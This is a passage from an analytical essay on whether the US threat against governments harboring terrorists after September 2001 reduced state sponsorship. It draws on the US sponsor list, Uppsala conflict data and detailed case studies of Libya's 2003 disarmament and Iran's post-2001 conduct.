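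Under American law, the president can remove a country from the list in two ways. He can certify that its leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that its government does not support terrorism and that it has promised not to do so in future. He can also give Congress 45 days' notice and certify that the existing government has given no support for six months and has made the same promise. Both routes require assurances from the sponsor, but it has no comparable assurance that the president will act or that his successor will uphold the decision. A government that had seen Sudan wait for removal and Cuba removed and then relisted had reason to put p0, its chance of punishment after complying, fairly high.

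Washington has added no first-time entries to its list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1993. Bush's threat could have deterred governments from becoming sponsors at all, but eight of those years had passed before he made it. New listings should have become easier in 2004, when Congress widened one definition of support to cover governments that knowingly let terrorists use their territory, yet no first-time listings followed. Washington's reluctance to list governments whose help it wanted is at least as likely an explanation as deterrence.

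### Sponsors that Washington did not list

When Byman reviewed the US list of state sponsors of terrorism in May 2008, it had five members: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. He thought only Iran and Syria were still a problem, and that both were much less involved in international terrorism than in the 1980s. He called this apparent success for American policy "an artifact of bad list management", because much of the remaining sponsorship came from governments that Washington had never listed. Pakistan was the most important omission. Venezuela supported the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, and the governments in Iraq, Yemen and the Palestinian territories deliberately ignored their citizens' support for terrorists.

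Byman's criteria would remove Cuba, North Korea and Sudan from the 2008 list of state sponsors, leaving two. Adding Pakistan and Venezuela makes four active sponsors, and including the three governments that tolerated militant groups brings the total to seven. The list also had seven members in September 2001, so by this count the number of sponsors had not fallen.

However, this comparison makes the threat look less effective than it may have been, because the 2001 list needs the same correction. Pakistan had long been helping groups that fought India in Kashmir, and Afghanistan under the Taliban would have been an obvious addition. Byman calls the unlisted governments "new" sponsors, but some of them were already sponsors in 2001. His evidence shows that the shrinking list exaggerated the fall in sponsorship, but not that sponsorship moved from listed to unlisted states after 2001. Calculating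 the true change would require a corrected count for both years.

The list also can't show partial changes in support, because a government is either on it or off it. Byman distinguishes states that control a militant group from those that coordinate with one or merely keep in contact. Syria created and controlled al-Sa'iqa, a Palestinian group it used against Yasir Arafat, the leader of the rival Fatah movement. Iran reportedly kept in contact with many Sunni jihadist groups but coordinated little with them. A sponsor that went from control to contact would have given up most of its involvement, yet its entry on the list would look the same. The list would miss the partial restraint that Trager and Zagorcheva expect from a successful threat.

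### A decline that began before the threat

The US list of state sponsors of terrorism does not clearly match the three phases that Collins describes in *State-Sponsored Terrorism*. The list had four countries in 1979, six in 1988 and seven from 1993, so it was longest during Collins's intermediate phase, from 1990 to 2001. The long decline that Collins describes must therefore rest on a broader judgment of which states sponsored which groups, and how heavily.

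Testing whether the threat deepened an existing decline in sponsorship requires an estimate of how far sponsorship would have fallen anyway. As a hypothetical example, if the number of active sponsors fell from 20 in 1986 to 14 in 2001, or by 0.4 a year, the same trend would leave 10 in 2011. An actual count of 10 in 2011 would then show no visible effect of the threat. A count of 7 would be three below the trend, and the threat would be one of several possible explanations.

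Even this calculation could mislead, because sponsorship may not fall in a straight line. If the Soviet collapse caused much of the decline within a few years around 1990, the underlying trend by 2001 was flatter than 0.4 a year. The remaining sponsors were also probably the most determined, so the decline would be expected to slow. The threat might therefore have had some effect even if the count only kept falling at the old rate.

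Collins describes the decline as steady, which fits a continuing trend better than a sudden drop after September 2001. The boundary between the second and third phases is weak evidence either way, because almost anyone dividing the history of terrorism into periods would put one at 2001.

State support could also fall without any sponsor changing its mind, if militants raised more of their own money and had less need to ask governments for it. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001) concluded that state support was no longer the only source of outside help for insurgents, or necessarily the most important one. Diasporas were sustaining several strong insurgencies, and refugees and other guerrilla groups sometimes helped as well. The study was published ten weeks after the attacks, so it essentially describes the 1990s.

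How far this had gone is disputed. In *Historical trends in external support in civil wars*, Karlén argues that diasporas, rich individuals and other private backers may help but cannot match the scale or range of state support. He still regards states as by far the most important outside supporters in civil wars.

### Help for rebels in civil wars

Karlén's figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project. Its External Support Dataset is a useful check on the American list because it does not depend on whom Washington chose to accuse. For each year from 1975 to 2017, it covers every armed conflict in which at least one side was a government and the fighting killed at least 25 people.

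The rules are in Meier (2022), in *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook*. Support means that an outsider deliberately gives one of the warring parties help of military value in order to assist it in that conflict. The codebook lists ten kinds:

- troops
- access to military infrastructure, or joint operations
- weapons
- materiel and logistics
- training and expertise
- funding
- intelligence
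- access to territory
- other support
- support of an unknown kind

Access to territory comes closest to harboring.

The dataset's basic unit is the triad-year, which combines an outside supporter, the party it helps and that party's opponent in a given year. If two states arm the same rebels against the same government in 2005, the dataset has two rows, one for each state. UCDP also publishes two condensed versions. The actor-year version lists both supporters in a single row for the rebels, and the dyad-year version adds any outside support the government received. Counting the states that sponsored rebels requires the triad-year version, because it is the only one that gives each supporter its own row.

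*External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2023) finds that the number of outside supporters rose sharply, that a larger share of interventions favoured governments, and that direct military intervention became the main form of support.

The total number of supporters includes those that helped governments, as well as armed groups that helped either side, so its rise does not necessarily refute the deterrence reading. UCDP also counts each state in a coalition separately, so one joint operation can add many supporters at once. Karlén notes that at least 18 states gave support during the Libyan civil war of 2011.

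The growing share of help to governments is equally ambiguous. If the number of supporters backing rebels rose from 15 out of 30 to 20 out of 60, their share would fall from a half to a third. States also moved towards direct intervention, but the harboring doctrine was not mainly about that kind of involvement. A state that sends its own army into a neighbour's war acts openly, whereas much of the appeal of sponsoring militants is that the sponsor can deny it.

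Karlén's chapter addresses the question more directly because it separates support for rebels from support for governments, though it uses an earlier version of the data that ends in 2009. Outside states were involved in a fairly stable share of internal conflicts, about two-thirds, but the recipients of their help changed. After the attacks of September 2001, he writes, "very few rebel groups have received support", while help to governments rose sharply.

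This is the strongest statistical evidence that state support for militants fell at about the right time. Karlén suggests that support may have fallen because, once governments everywhere were calling rebels terrorists, backing them damaged a state's reputation more and helping another government fight them became more respectable. If so, the American campaign against terrorism helped reduce support by changing how it affected a state's reputation. Karlén does not suggest that sponsors feared an attack.

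His series also ends before the uprisings of 2011. In Libya that year, Qatar gave the rebels rifles, anti-tank missiles and infantry training, and its special forces appeared at the front. Karlén names Syria and Ukraine among the later wars in which outsiders supported both sides. Whatever had kept states from arming rebels after 2001 did not stop all of them ten years later. But Qatar was not on the American list, so its conduct is weak evidence of whether the listed sponsors were still afraid.

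### Why rebels and terrorists need separate counts

Civil war rebels and terrorist groups overlap but are not the same. Karlén ranks the outside states that most often supported a side in a civil war between 1975 and 2009. The top ten are the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), China, Cuba, France, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Libya, Sudan and the United Kingdom. Only Cuba, Libya and Sudan were on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2001. Iran is not in the top ten, perhaps partly because Karlén counts how often a state gave support and to how many parties, but not how much it gave. A single large and lasting commitment, such as Iran's to Hezbollah, counts for little in such a ranking.

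Some acts that put a state on the American list would not appear in the Uppsala data. The State Department listed North Korea in 1988 after investigators blamed it for bombing a South Korean airliner, but the bombing alone would not count as support for a rebel group. Letting fugitives live quietly in Havana would not count either, because they are not a warring party. Meier's codebook also excludes help from charities, diasporas, businesses and private individuals.

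Passive sponsorship largely falls outside the data too, because UCDP counts support only if it is intended to help one side win. The codebook excludes support that results from state weakness, such as rebels slipping across a border that the government cannot guard. It would probably also exclude what Byman calls unconcern. His example is Canada, which let supporters of the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan rebel group, raise money with little interference, partly because it did not see them as a threat. If governments responded to the American threat by ending active help but still tolerating the same groups, the UCDP figures would show a fall in sponsorship, even though those governments would still meet Bush's definition, which covered harboring.

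Covert aid is difficult to code. The researchers use press and NGO reports, academic publications and UN documents. They record support as alleged when they cannot confirm it from a credible source but the allegation is widespread and influential. They ignore accusations against a rival in state-controlled media unless a third party repeats them. When they know that a state helped but not how, they record the type of support as unknown. The two condensed versions of the dataset leave out alleged support, so they are likely to undercount the most secretive sponsors.

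These categories make it possible to look for support that became covert after 2001. If confirmed support for rebels fell while alleged support rose, concealment would be a more plausible explanation than restraint. That result would still need careful interpretation, because journalists and NGOs may have become better at finding such support over the same years, which would push the figures in the other direction.

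### The missing before-and-after figures

The most direct test would compare how many states backed rebels, and how many gave them refuge, each year before and after 2001. Neither count is available. Karlén charts the number of conflicts in which rebels had state support, not the number of states that supported them, and the codebook describes the variables without giving totals.

The calculation itself is simple for anyone with the triad-year file. One keeps the rows in which a state gave confirmed support to a non-state group in an active conflict, and counts each supporting state once a year. The change is then

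average for 2002–2017 − average for 1985–2000

which compares sixteen years with sixteen years. It leaves out 2001, because the threat came in September. For refuge, one keeps only the rows that record access to territory.

The earlier period includes the last years of the Cold War, when support for rebels was more common, so subtracting one from the other would probably overstate the threat's effect. Comparing 1992–2000 with 2002–2010, nine years each, would avoid most of that problem. The comparison should also use the number of sponsors per active rebel group. If 30 states backed rebels when 60 groups were active and 20 did so when 40 were active, the number of sponsors would have fallen by a third, but there would still be one for every two groups. This adjustment matters because the Uppsala data are incomplete for years without active fighting, so sponsors can disappear from the count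 when a war ends even if they keep funding the group.

Karlén's observation describes a chart, and a short search found no study that tests statistically for a break at 2001, although one may exist.

UCDP's main conflict datasets now run to 2025, but as of mid-2026 its External Support Dataset still ended in 2017. The main datasets count outside governments that sent troops into a conflict as secondary warring parties, but they do not record who supplied weapons, money or refuge. The American list is therefore the main running record of sponsorship since 2017. Washington's reasons for changing it in those years have included investment in Syria as well as terrorism.

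### Testing the four readings against the figures

Karlén's finding is the best statistical support for the deterrence reading because its timing fits. If, as he suggests, states stopped backing rebels because it damaged their reputations, those that cared most about their standing abroad should have cut back most. If they stopped because they feared American force, the largest cuts should have come from the listed sponsors, especially those within easy reach of American troops. Researchers could make this comparison with the triad-year file, which names each supporter, but with only seven listed states, the result would depend heavily on one or two of them.

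The decline in sponsorship started a decade before 2001, which supports the view that it had causes other than the harboring doctrine. The shift in state support from rebels to governments after 2001 is harder to explain this way, because a gradual loss of revolutionary zeal would not produce such a sudden change. The end of particular wars might explain some of the shift, and so might a greater need for help among governments facing insurgencies.

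World totals are almost useless for judging whether the harboring doctrine backfired. If it did, groups fighting American soldiers would have received more arms, transit and refuge, in practice from a handful of states around Iraq and Afghanistan. If support fell everywhere else, the world total could easily fall even though two or three of these governments had begun arming insurgents. A better test would use the entries for those two wars and count alleged as well as confirmed support, since a state that feared an American attack would have hidden its support.

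The data lack the information needed to test the conditional reading. They record who helped whom, with what kind of support and in which year, but not what Washington demanded, what it offered in return, whether the other government believed the offer or whether that government could have stopped the group if it had tried. That information exists only in the histories of individual governments, and it is fullest for Libya.

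## Libya: what moved Qaddafi in 2003

On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Defenders of the harboring doctrine often count this as its best result, although the announcement concerned weapons, and a government can give those up while still sheltering militants. Libya also retreated from terrorism, but mostly before 2001 and under different pressures.

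### The retreat from terrorism

Muammar Qaddafi, who took power in a coup in 1969, gave foreign militants money, training and rent-free offices. On April 5, 1986, Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers and killed three people. Ten days later the United States sent more than 100 aircraft against Libyan airfields, training camps and Qaddafi's headquarters.

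American officials later disagreed about whether the raid had subdued Qaddafi. George Shultz, secretary of state at the time, wrote in his memoirs that after a flurry of revenge Qaddafi "retreated into the desert". A 1997 Pentagon study concluded that Libya had kept up a revenge campaign for years through other groups. Jentleson and Whytock cite both and give evidence that supports the Pentagon study. The Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group, and the Japanese Red Army attacked American and British targets in five countries on Libya's behalf. On December 21, 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people, 189 of them American. On September 19, 1989, another bomb brought down the French airliner UTA 772 over Niger and killed 171.

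Blakely's 2010 thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Libyan Conversion in Three Acts*, lists Libyan-backed attacks by year. The table gives the totals for each period.

| Period | Attacks with Libyan backing |
|---|---|
| 1981–1983 | 9 |
| 1984–1985 | 42 |
| 1986, before the air strikes | 9 |
| 1986, after the air strikes | 10 |
| 1987 | 7 |
| 1988–1990 | 5 |
| 1991–2000 | 1 |

Of these 83 attacks, 82 came before 1991. The yearly count had been zero since 1994 when President Bush threatened state sponsors in September 2001, so his threat could not have lowered it.

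The raid may have reduced the number of attacks, which fell in 1986 from about 2.6 a month before the strikes to about 1.2 a month after them. But Collins found in *Dissuading State Support of Terrorism* that although there were fewer attacks in the years after the raid, they killed far more people. The two airliner bombings alone killed 441. Trager and Zagorcheva expect a threatened sponsor to give up the largest attacks first, but Libya did the reverse.

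Collins gives most of the credit to the United Nations sanctions of 1992, after which Libya essentially dismantled its programme of support for terrorists. But his own yearly counts show that the attacks had nearly stopped before the sanctions began, so sanctions may explain why Libya dismantled the programme but not why it was already using it so little. Blakely thinks defeat in Chad mattered most. After losing there in 1987, with about 15,000 troops deployed, Libya cut back its military interventions, its help to insurgents and its terrorism, at a time when low oil prices had left it with less to spend. Blakely's explanation has the advantage of covering all three cutbacks, but the defeat followed the air strikes so closely that the counts cannot separate their effects.

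In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. They demanded that Libya surrender the men, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, compensate the families and end all support for terrorism. The Security Council banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it in 1992, and the following year it froze Libyan funds abroad and restricted sales of oil equipment. Libya's output fell by 30 percent in 1993, and Qaddafi put down an attempted coup. Islamist groups then took up arms against him, and about 600 people died between 1995 and 1998. In 1998 Libya issued the first Interpol arrest warrant for Osama bin Laden, so Qaddafi was al-Qaida's enemy well before the United States told other governments to choose a side.

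The Lockerbie bargain also required assurance. In August 1998 the United States and Britain proposed to try the suspects before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Qaddafi suspected that they would use the trial against his government, and in February 1999 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, wrote to assure him that they would not. The suspects arrived in the Netherlands on April 5, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions.

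Libya expelled the Abu Nidal Organization the same year. It also closed training camps, broke with other radical Palestinian groups and extradited suspected terrorists to Egypt, Jordan and Yemen. The United States would later demand such steps under the harboring doctrine. Jentleson and Whytock take this list from an article published in the spring of 2001, so Libya had acted before the doctrine existed.

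The doctrine may still have affected Libya's conduct after September 11. Qaddafi was among the first leaders to condemn the attacks, and within days Libya was helping American investigators, giving them a list of suspects. But in June 2004 American officials disclosed what they said was evidence that his government had plotted to assassinate Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia in 2003, the same year that American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein.

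In March 2003 Libya told the Americans and British that it was ready to accept civil liability for the Lockerbie bombing, and in August it agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each person killed. The settlement mattered a great deal to relations with Washington, but it dealt with a crime committed fifteen years earlier, and no militant group lost a refuge because of it.

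### The talks about weapons

In May 1999, a month after the handover of the suspects, American, British and Libyan officials began secret talks. Washington suspended the talks in 2000 because it feared leaks during the presidential election. Libya, meanwhile, was buying equipment from A. Q. Khan, who headed a Pakistani network that sold nuclear technology on the black market. In September 2000 Libya received two advanced centrifuges for enriching uranium, and it had ordered 10,000 more.

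The pressure grew after September 11. Libya's foreign minister, Abdul Rahman Shalgham, recalled that Bush sent word through Algeria's president that if Qaddafi did not get rid of his weapons, Bush would destroy them and everything else. The American diplomat William Burns resumed the talks that October. He found the Libyans helpful on terrorism but "nervous about hidden agendas" when he raised the nuclear programme, and he told them Washington had no interest in removing Qaddafi. Around the end of 2001, according to Pauly's chapter *They Will Laugh at Us*, Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant.

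Britain kept the weapons talks going. Michael O'Brien, a Foreign Office minister, raised the subject with Qaddafi in August 2002 and got an encouraging answer. Prime Minister Tony Blair followed with a letter. Early in 2003, Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam approached MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and offered to clear up the matter. Negotiations began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, but three rounds between April and August achieved little.

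In October, American and British intelligence intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and found five containers of centrifuge parts. John Bolton, a hard-line State Department official who knew nothing of the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the White House kept it quiet and the negotiators told the Libyans in private. Within two weeks Libya had let in a team of inspectors, though its officials still claimed they wanted only nuclear power. On November 20 the negotiators gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the purchases with the head of Libya's nuclear programme, along with a friendly message from Bush. During a second inspection, from December 1 to 12, the Libyans admitted they had wanted a bomb and handed over designs for a warhead.

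News of Saddam Hussein's capture broke on December 14. Blair telephoned Qaddafi a few days later, and Libya made its announcement on the 19th.

### The case for the threat

To argue that American threats had moved Qaddafi, Bush and Cheney relied mainly on timing. Libya began to bargain in earnest as American troops prepared to invade Iraq, and it finished within a week of Saddam's capture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Carrot or stick* reported that some observers at the time thought the approach in March was no coincidence. In his State of the Union address in January 2004, Bush contrasted nine months of successful talks with Libya with twelve years of failed diplomacy with Iraq, and implied that the talks with Libya had succeeded because governments now believed American threats.

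Apostolou (2003), in *Between Iraq & a Hard Place*, argued that if friendlier relations had been changing Qaddafi's mind, Libya would have cut back its weapons work once the UN suspended sanctions in 1999, but it seemed to have expanded it. He was writing two days after the announcement, for an advocacy institute founded after September 11 to work on terrorism, but the later record supports him. Libya acquired the advanced centrifuges in 2000, received uranium compounds in 2001 and 2002, and tested centrifuges successfully in 2002, though without nuclear material in them.

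These purchases make it hard to believe that relief from sanctions had already persuaded Qaddafi to disarm. They are equally hard to reconcile with the explanation that he disarmed because he feared an American attack. Libya decided to revive its nuclear programme in July 1995, while UN sanctions were in full force, and paid for the enrichment plant within months of September 11. The programme had grown under heavy pressure, under lighter pressure and again when the danger of an American attack increased.

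Stevens (2017), in *The Libyan Debate*, argues more carefully that ordinary diplomacy cannot explain why Libya gave in when it did. He concedes that the Bush administration made no explicit threat and set no deadline, but argues that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq implicitly threatened Qaddafi's survival, and that veiled warnings left diplomats room to settle. Shalgham's account of the message through Algeria contradicts the claim that there was no explicit threat. If Shalgham remembered the message correctly, Qaddafi received a very explicit threat in 2001 and kept buying.

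### The replies

Indyk (2004), who led the secret talks of 1999, reported in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand* that at the first meeting Libyan representatives offered to give up their weapons programmes. They specifically offered to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and open Libya's facilities to inspectors. Libya repeated the offer that October. The Clinton administration did not pursue it because it had made progress on Lockerbie a condition of any further dealings. It also thought the chemical programme posed no imminent danger and believed that the nuclear programme "barely existed". American sanctions would stay in place until Libya had dealt with the weapons.

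The offer shows that Qaddafi was willing to trade away some of his weapons four years before the invasion of Iraq. It is weaker evidence that he would have given up the nuclear programme, since nobody tested the offer and Libya bought better centrifuges the next year. Pauly describes this as Qaddafi's policy since the early 1990s of exploring a settlement while still working on a bomb in case that failed. Indyk was defending his own diplomacy, as Bush was defending his war, but Indyk did credit Bush with completing the job.

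Leverett (2004), in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb*, is harder to dismiss as a partisan because he had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff. He wrote that the president had misrepresented the lesson of Libya by tying it to Iraq. In his account, isolation and sanctions had worn the Libyans down, and they decided in the late 1990s to seek normal relations with Washington. He recalled that American and British officials later gave them what he called a script for what they had to do and say to settle the Lockerbie case.

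Libyan officials denied that anyone had forced them. Shalgham said that Libya had acted of "its own free will", and Seif al-Islam called the agreement good for both sides. But Qaddafi told Blair that he did not want to look as if he had capitulated to Washington, so the officials would probably have said this even if they had been forced.

The economic motive is easier to check. American companies had built much of the Libyan oil industry, and the head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for spare parts. In 2003 Libya produced about half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s. But higher prices had doubled its oil revenue, from under $6 billion in 1998 to almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003. Libya had good reason to want American technology, but it was under less financial strain when it disarmed than when it had refused to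 disarm.

### Comparing Libya with itself

Because Qaddafi ruled throughout, Libya allows a comparison between periods without a change of leader. Jentleson and Whytock divide American policy into three phases.

The United States used the most force against Libya from 1981 to 1988 but achieved the least in that period. It bombed the country, embargoed its oil and covertly tried to overthrow Qaddafi, which left him nothing to gain by giving in. European allies did not join the oil embargo, and Italy's share of Libyan oil exports rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 1987. The air strikes were meant to encourage a coup but strengthened Qaddafi against his rivals.

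From 1989 to 1998 Washington asked for less and had the Security Council's support. Terrorism declined, but weapons work continued. The policy lacked rewards for concessions. Early in 1992 Qaddafi sounded out Washington through the former official William Rogers and the former senator Gary Hart, but both found little interest there.

From 1999 to 2003, Washington tied specific rewards to specific Libyan concessions. Inside Libya, officials who wanted foreign investment had prevailed over those who wanted to keep defying the West. Jentleson and Whytock say the credibility of American force contributed to the success but was probably not the most important cause.

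The comparison shows that force alone had failed, but not how much force contributed in 2003. American aims, the coalition, the sanctions, the Libyan economy and the Islamist opposition all changed between the phases, and the invasion of Iraq occurred during the successful phase. Blakely similarly objects that most accounts of the case cannot separate the effects of pressure and engagement, because the two occurred together.

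Pauly uses shorter intervals. For each of seven dates, he rates how believable and how painful the threat was and how believable the assurance was, and he records whether Libya made a nuclear concession.

| Date | Credibility of threat | Severity of threat | Credibility of assurance | Nuclear concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Low | Low | Not rated | No |
| 1986 | High | High | Low | No |
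| 1995 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1998 | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2001 | Higher | High | Low | No |
| March 2003 | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |
| December 2003 | Higher | Higher | High | Yes |

Qaddafi had faced a credible American threat since 1986, but he gave up his weapons programs only once he also had a credible assurance that doing so would not be used against him. The invasion of Iraq at first made such an assurance harder to believe. Qaddafi told his foreign minister that if he admitted to having weapons, the Americans and British would use the admission against him, as he thought they had done with Saddam.

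Pauly leaves out support for terrorism, so the table has no row for April 1999, when Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects after assurances from Annan. Pauly rates the threat Libya faced then as only medium in severity, so the case would support his argument about assurance and weaken the claim that only fear of invasion could move Qaddafi.

The two studies disagree about when Washington stopped trying to overthrow Qaddafi. Jentleson and Whytock say 1991, when President George H. W. Bush suspended covert operations, and Pauly says 1998. If Jentleson and Whytock are right, Libya rejected a limited American demand for most of the 1990s, whereas if Pauly is right, it had no limited demand to accept until 1998.

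Libya's behaviour before and after Saddam's capture is the best test of Cheney's version, in which the capture frightened Qaddafi into a deal. Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its nuclear programme before the capture. Afterwards it suggested postponing the announcement and asked for promises that the United States would not try to overthrow its government. William Tobey, then on the National Security Council staff, recalled that Qaddafi raised two worries in his half-hour call with Blair. He did not want people to compare him with Saddam and conclude that he had surrendered, and he feared that the United States would attack once he admitted to having the weapons. Blair promised a positive response if Qaddafi was explicit about the programmes and ending them. Only the second worry concerned assurance, but neither suggests that the capture had hurried him.

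Pauly's ratings are still one scholar's judgments, made after the outcome was known. He also treats the threat as constant from March to December 2003, which is debatable because of the seizure of the BBC China. Seif al-Islam said the Americans and British had reassured his father, by handling the seizure discreetly, that they were not looking for a pretext to attack. But the seizure also proved that Libya was lying, and George Tenet, the CIA director, said he had hoped to use it to increase Libya's incentive to disarm. It therefore probably made both the threat and the assurance more believable.

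The table also has no row that combines a high assurance with a weak threat, so it cannot show whether assurance would have been enough without the war in Iraq. It is still good evidence that fear alone was not enough to produce a nuclear concession.

### The compliance condition at three dates

The compliance condition can apply to the weapons if B is the value of the programme to Qaddafi and K is the harm he would suffer by abandoning it, including humiliation. The figures below are invented, with C = 100, but follow the direction of the evidence.

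| Date | p1, attack if he refuses | p0, attack if he complies | Punishment avoided | B + K | Concedes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1986 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 15 | No |
| Late 2001 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 15 | 20 | No |
| December 2003 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 35 | 20 | Yes |

In 1986 Qaddafi believed that the Americans wanted to remove him whatever he did. He therefore saw the same risk whether or not he changed his behavior (p1 = p0), and heavier bombing could not have persuaded him to change it. The strikes also made weapons that could deter the United States more valuable to him, which raised B. He said in 1990 that if Libya had missiles able to reach New York, the Americans would no longer think about attacking it.

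By late 2001 p1 had risen. Burns was assuring the Libyans that Washington did not want to overthrow Qaddafi, but they did not trust him enough for p0 to fall very far. By December 2003 the private handling of the seizure, Bush's message and Blair's call had reduced p0. B may have fallen too, because a secret programme is worth less once the enemy has penetrated its main supplier.

With these figures, Qaddafi would not have conceded without both the rise in p1 since 1986 and the fall in p0. He concedes only if the avoided punishment exceeds B + K, which is 20. If p1 had still been 0.30 in December 2003, the avoided punishment would have been 15, and if p0 had still been 0.30, it would have been exactly 20. The war in Iraq was not necessary on these figures, because the avoided punishment would still have been 30 if p1 had stayed at its late-2001 level of 0.45. Nobody knows the real figures,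 and other plausible ones would make the war decisive.

Sanctions need a separate calculation because Libya was already under them. For sanctions, p1 equals 1, and complying is worth (1 − p0) times the harm they do. Suppose that harm is 30. If Qaddafi thought there was a 90 percent chance sanctions would stay even after he disarmed, complying would gain him only 3. If he put the chance at 20 percent, complying would gain him 24, which is more than the required 20 even if he had no fear of invasion. Those who credit diplomacy take roughly this view. The calculation also fits Qaddafi's conduct after 1992, when the cool American response to his overtures convinced Libyan officials that disarming would bring no reward.

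### The intervention of 2011 and its lesson

For several years the United States and Britain kept their side of the bargain. The United States lifted most of its sanctions, restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and soon afterwards took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in which each promised not to use force against the other's territory or political independence. The United States never made a formal written security promise. Bush and Blair wanted other governments to see that disarmament brought benefits, and they spoke of a Libyan model.

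In early 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and he sent his forces against them. New Lines Magazine's *How Obama Got Pulled Into Regime Change in Libya* recounts that the Arab League asked the Security Council for a no-fly zone and that European ministers pressed a hesitant Washington to act. The United States and its allies began air strikes in March to protect civilians. Common Dreams (2013) describes how the operation grew into a campaign to remove the government, with foreign training, weapons and battlefield intelligence for the rebels. Tripoli fell in August, and Qaddafi died in October.

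Burns, by then a senior official under President Barack Obama, later credited Qaddafi with keeping his side of the agreement on terrorism and nuclear weapons. The Americans attacked him instead over his treatment of his own people. Pauly concludes from the memoirs of those involved that the 2003 bargain played no part in the decision to attack. In his own account, Obama mentions only that a few younger staff members worried that countries such as Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons as protection against an American attack, and that the discussion then moved on.

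In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said that the Libyan deal had been a way to disarm the country before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in a speech the same month that Qaddafi had handed over his nuclear equipment and got nothing of substance in return. These statements are evidence of the lesson both governments wanted to draw, but they are weaker evidence that Qaddafi's fall changed what either government did. North Korea had already tested nuclear bombs in 2006 and 2009, and each government had an interest in justifying its own nuclear programme.

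The statements do identify a real gap in what Washington had offered. Blair's promise in 2003 covered an attack over the weapons Qaddafi was about to admit to, but not one over a later dispute that nobody foresaw. When such a dispute came, he had already given up the programme he hoped would deter an attack. A ruler who studies his case has to include in p0 every later reason the United States might have to turn on him. The same applies to sponsors of terrorism, especially those whose militant clients are their main means of striking back.

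## Iran: continued sponsorship under threat and attack

Iran is the clearest case of a state that uses militant clients to strike at stronger enemies. Daragahi (2026) traces Iran's network in *‘Axis of Resistance’* to the 1980s, when the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's clerical regime, founded and trained Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Badr Brigades in Iraq. The network later took in Hamas and Islamic Jihad in the Palestinian territories, the Houthis in Yemen and the militias that formed in Iraq after 2003. Since September 11, the United States has threatened Iran, killed the general who built up the network and twice joined Israel in bombing the country. Iran still backs these groups, although Iran or the groups held back at several dangerous moments.

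### Help against the Taliban

Iran helped the United States in the weeks after September 11. It had for years armed the Northern Alliance, the rebels fighting the Taliban, so the two governments shared an enemy. Ryan Crocker, an American diplomat, flew to Geneva to meet the Iranians. He recalled for the Carnegie Endowment (2021) a "discreet and productive dialogue" that continued in Paris, New York and Kabul.

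In December 2001 the Afghan factions met in Bonn to form a government, and the Northern Alliance's delegate, Yunus Qanooni, held out for a majority share. At about four in the morning the Iranian envoy, Javad Zarif, whispered to him that he would not get a better deal, and Qanooni gave in. *How Iran Won the Afghanistan Deal with the US in 2001* (2014), on the website of the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian, takes this account from James Dobbins, the American envoy at Bonn. A month after the conference, Iran pledged $500 million to rebuild Afghanistan. In RAND's *Time to Deal With Iran* (2004), Dobbins called this by far the largest sum from any neighbour or developing country.

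Through this cooperation, Iran was helping its own client, the Northern Alliance, take power with American air support. It did not have to give up any client, and the cooperation did not extend to other groups. In January 2002, Israeli commandos seized the Karine A, a ship carrying about 50 tons of weapons that Israel and the United States said Iran had supplied for the Palestinians. Iran denied supplying them.

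On January 29 President Bush named Iran, Iraq and North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". Two days later his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that Iran's support for terrorism and its weapons programmes contradicted any good intentions it had shown after September 11. In *Iran As Part of the Axis of Evil (Part II)*, Clawson (2002) examined her charge and acknowledged that Iran's Foreign Ministry had helped at Bonn.

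Mousavian says the talks continued after the speech but the Iranians were less interested in them. His account fits the dates better than Crocker's, in which the speech ended the cooperation abruptly. In *Engaging Iran*, an article from the United States Institute of Peace, Dobbins recounts that Iranian diplomats came to a donors' meeting in Geneva in March 2002 with the general who had overseen their aid to the Northern Alliance. They offered to house, clothe and train as many as 20,000 recruits for the new Afghan army. Dobbins says the Bush administration ignored the offer.

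The lesson Tehran drew from the episode matters more here than the date the talks ended. The American Conservative quotes Crocker's judgment that Iran's leaders concluded that the United States "remained implacably hostile" despite their help. In terms of the compliance condition, they had reason to think punishment was almost as likely if they complied (p0) as if they refused (p1). But Iran had not met the demand at issue, to stop supporting Hezbollah and the Palestinian groups. It had done Washington a large favour on another matter and received nothing in return, which is weaker evidence of how Washington would have treated full compliance.

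### The disputed offer of May 2003

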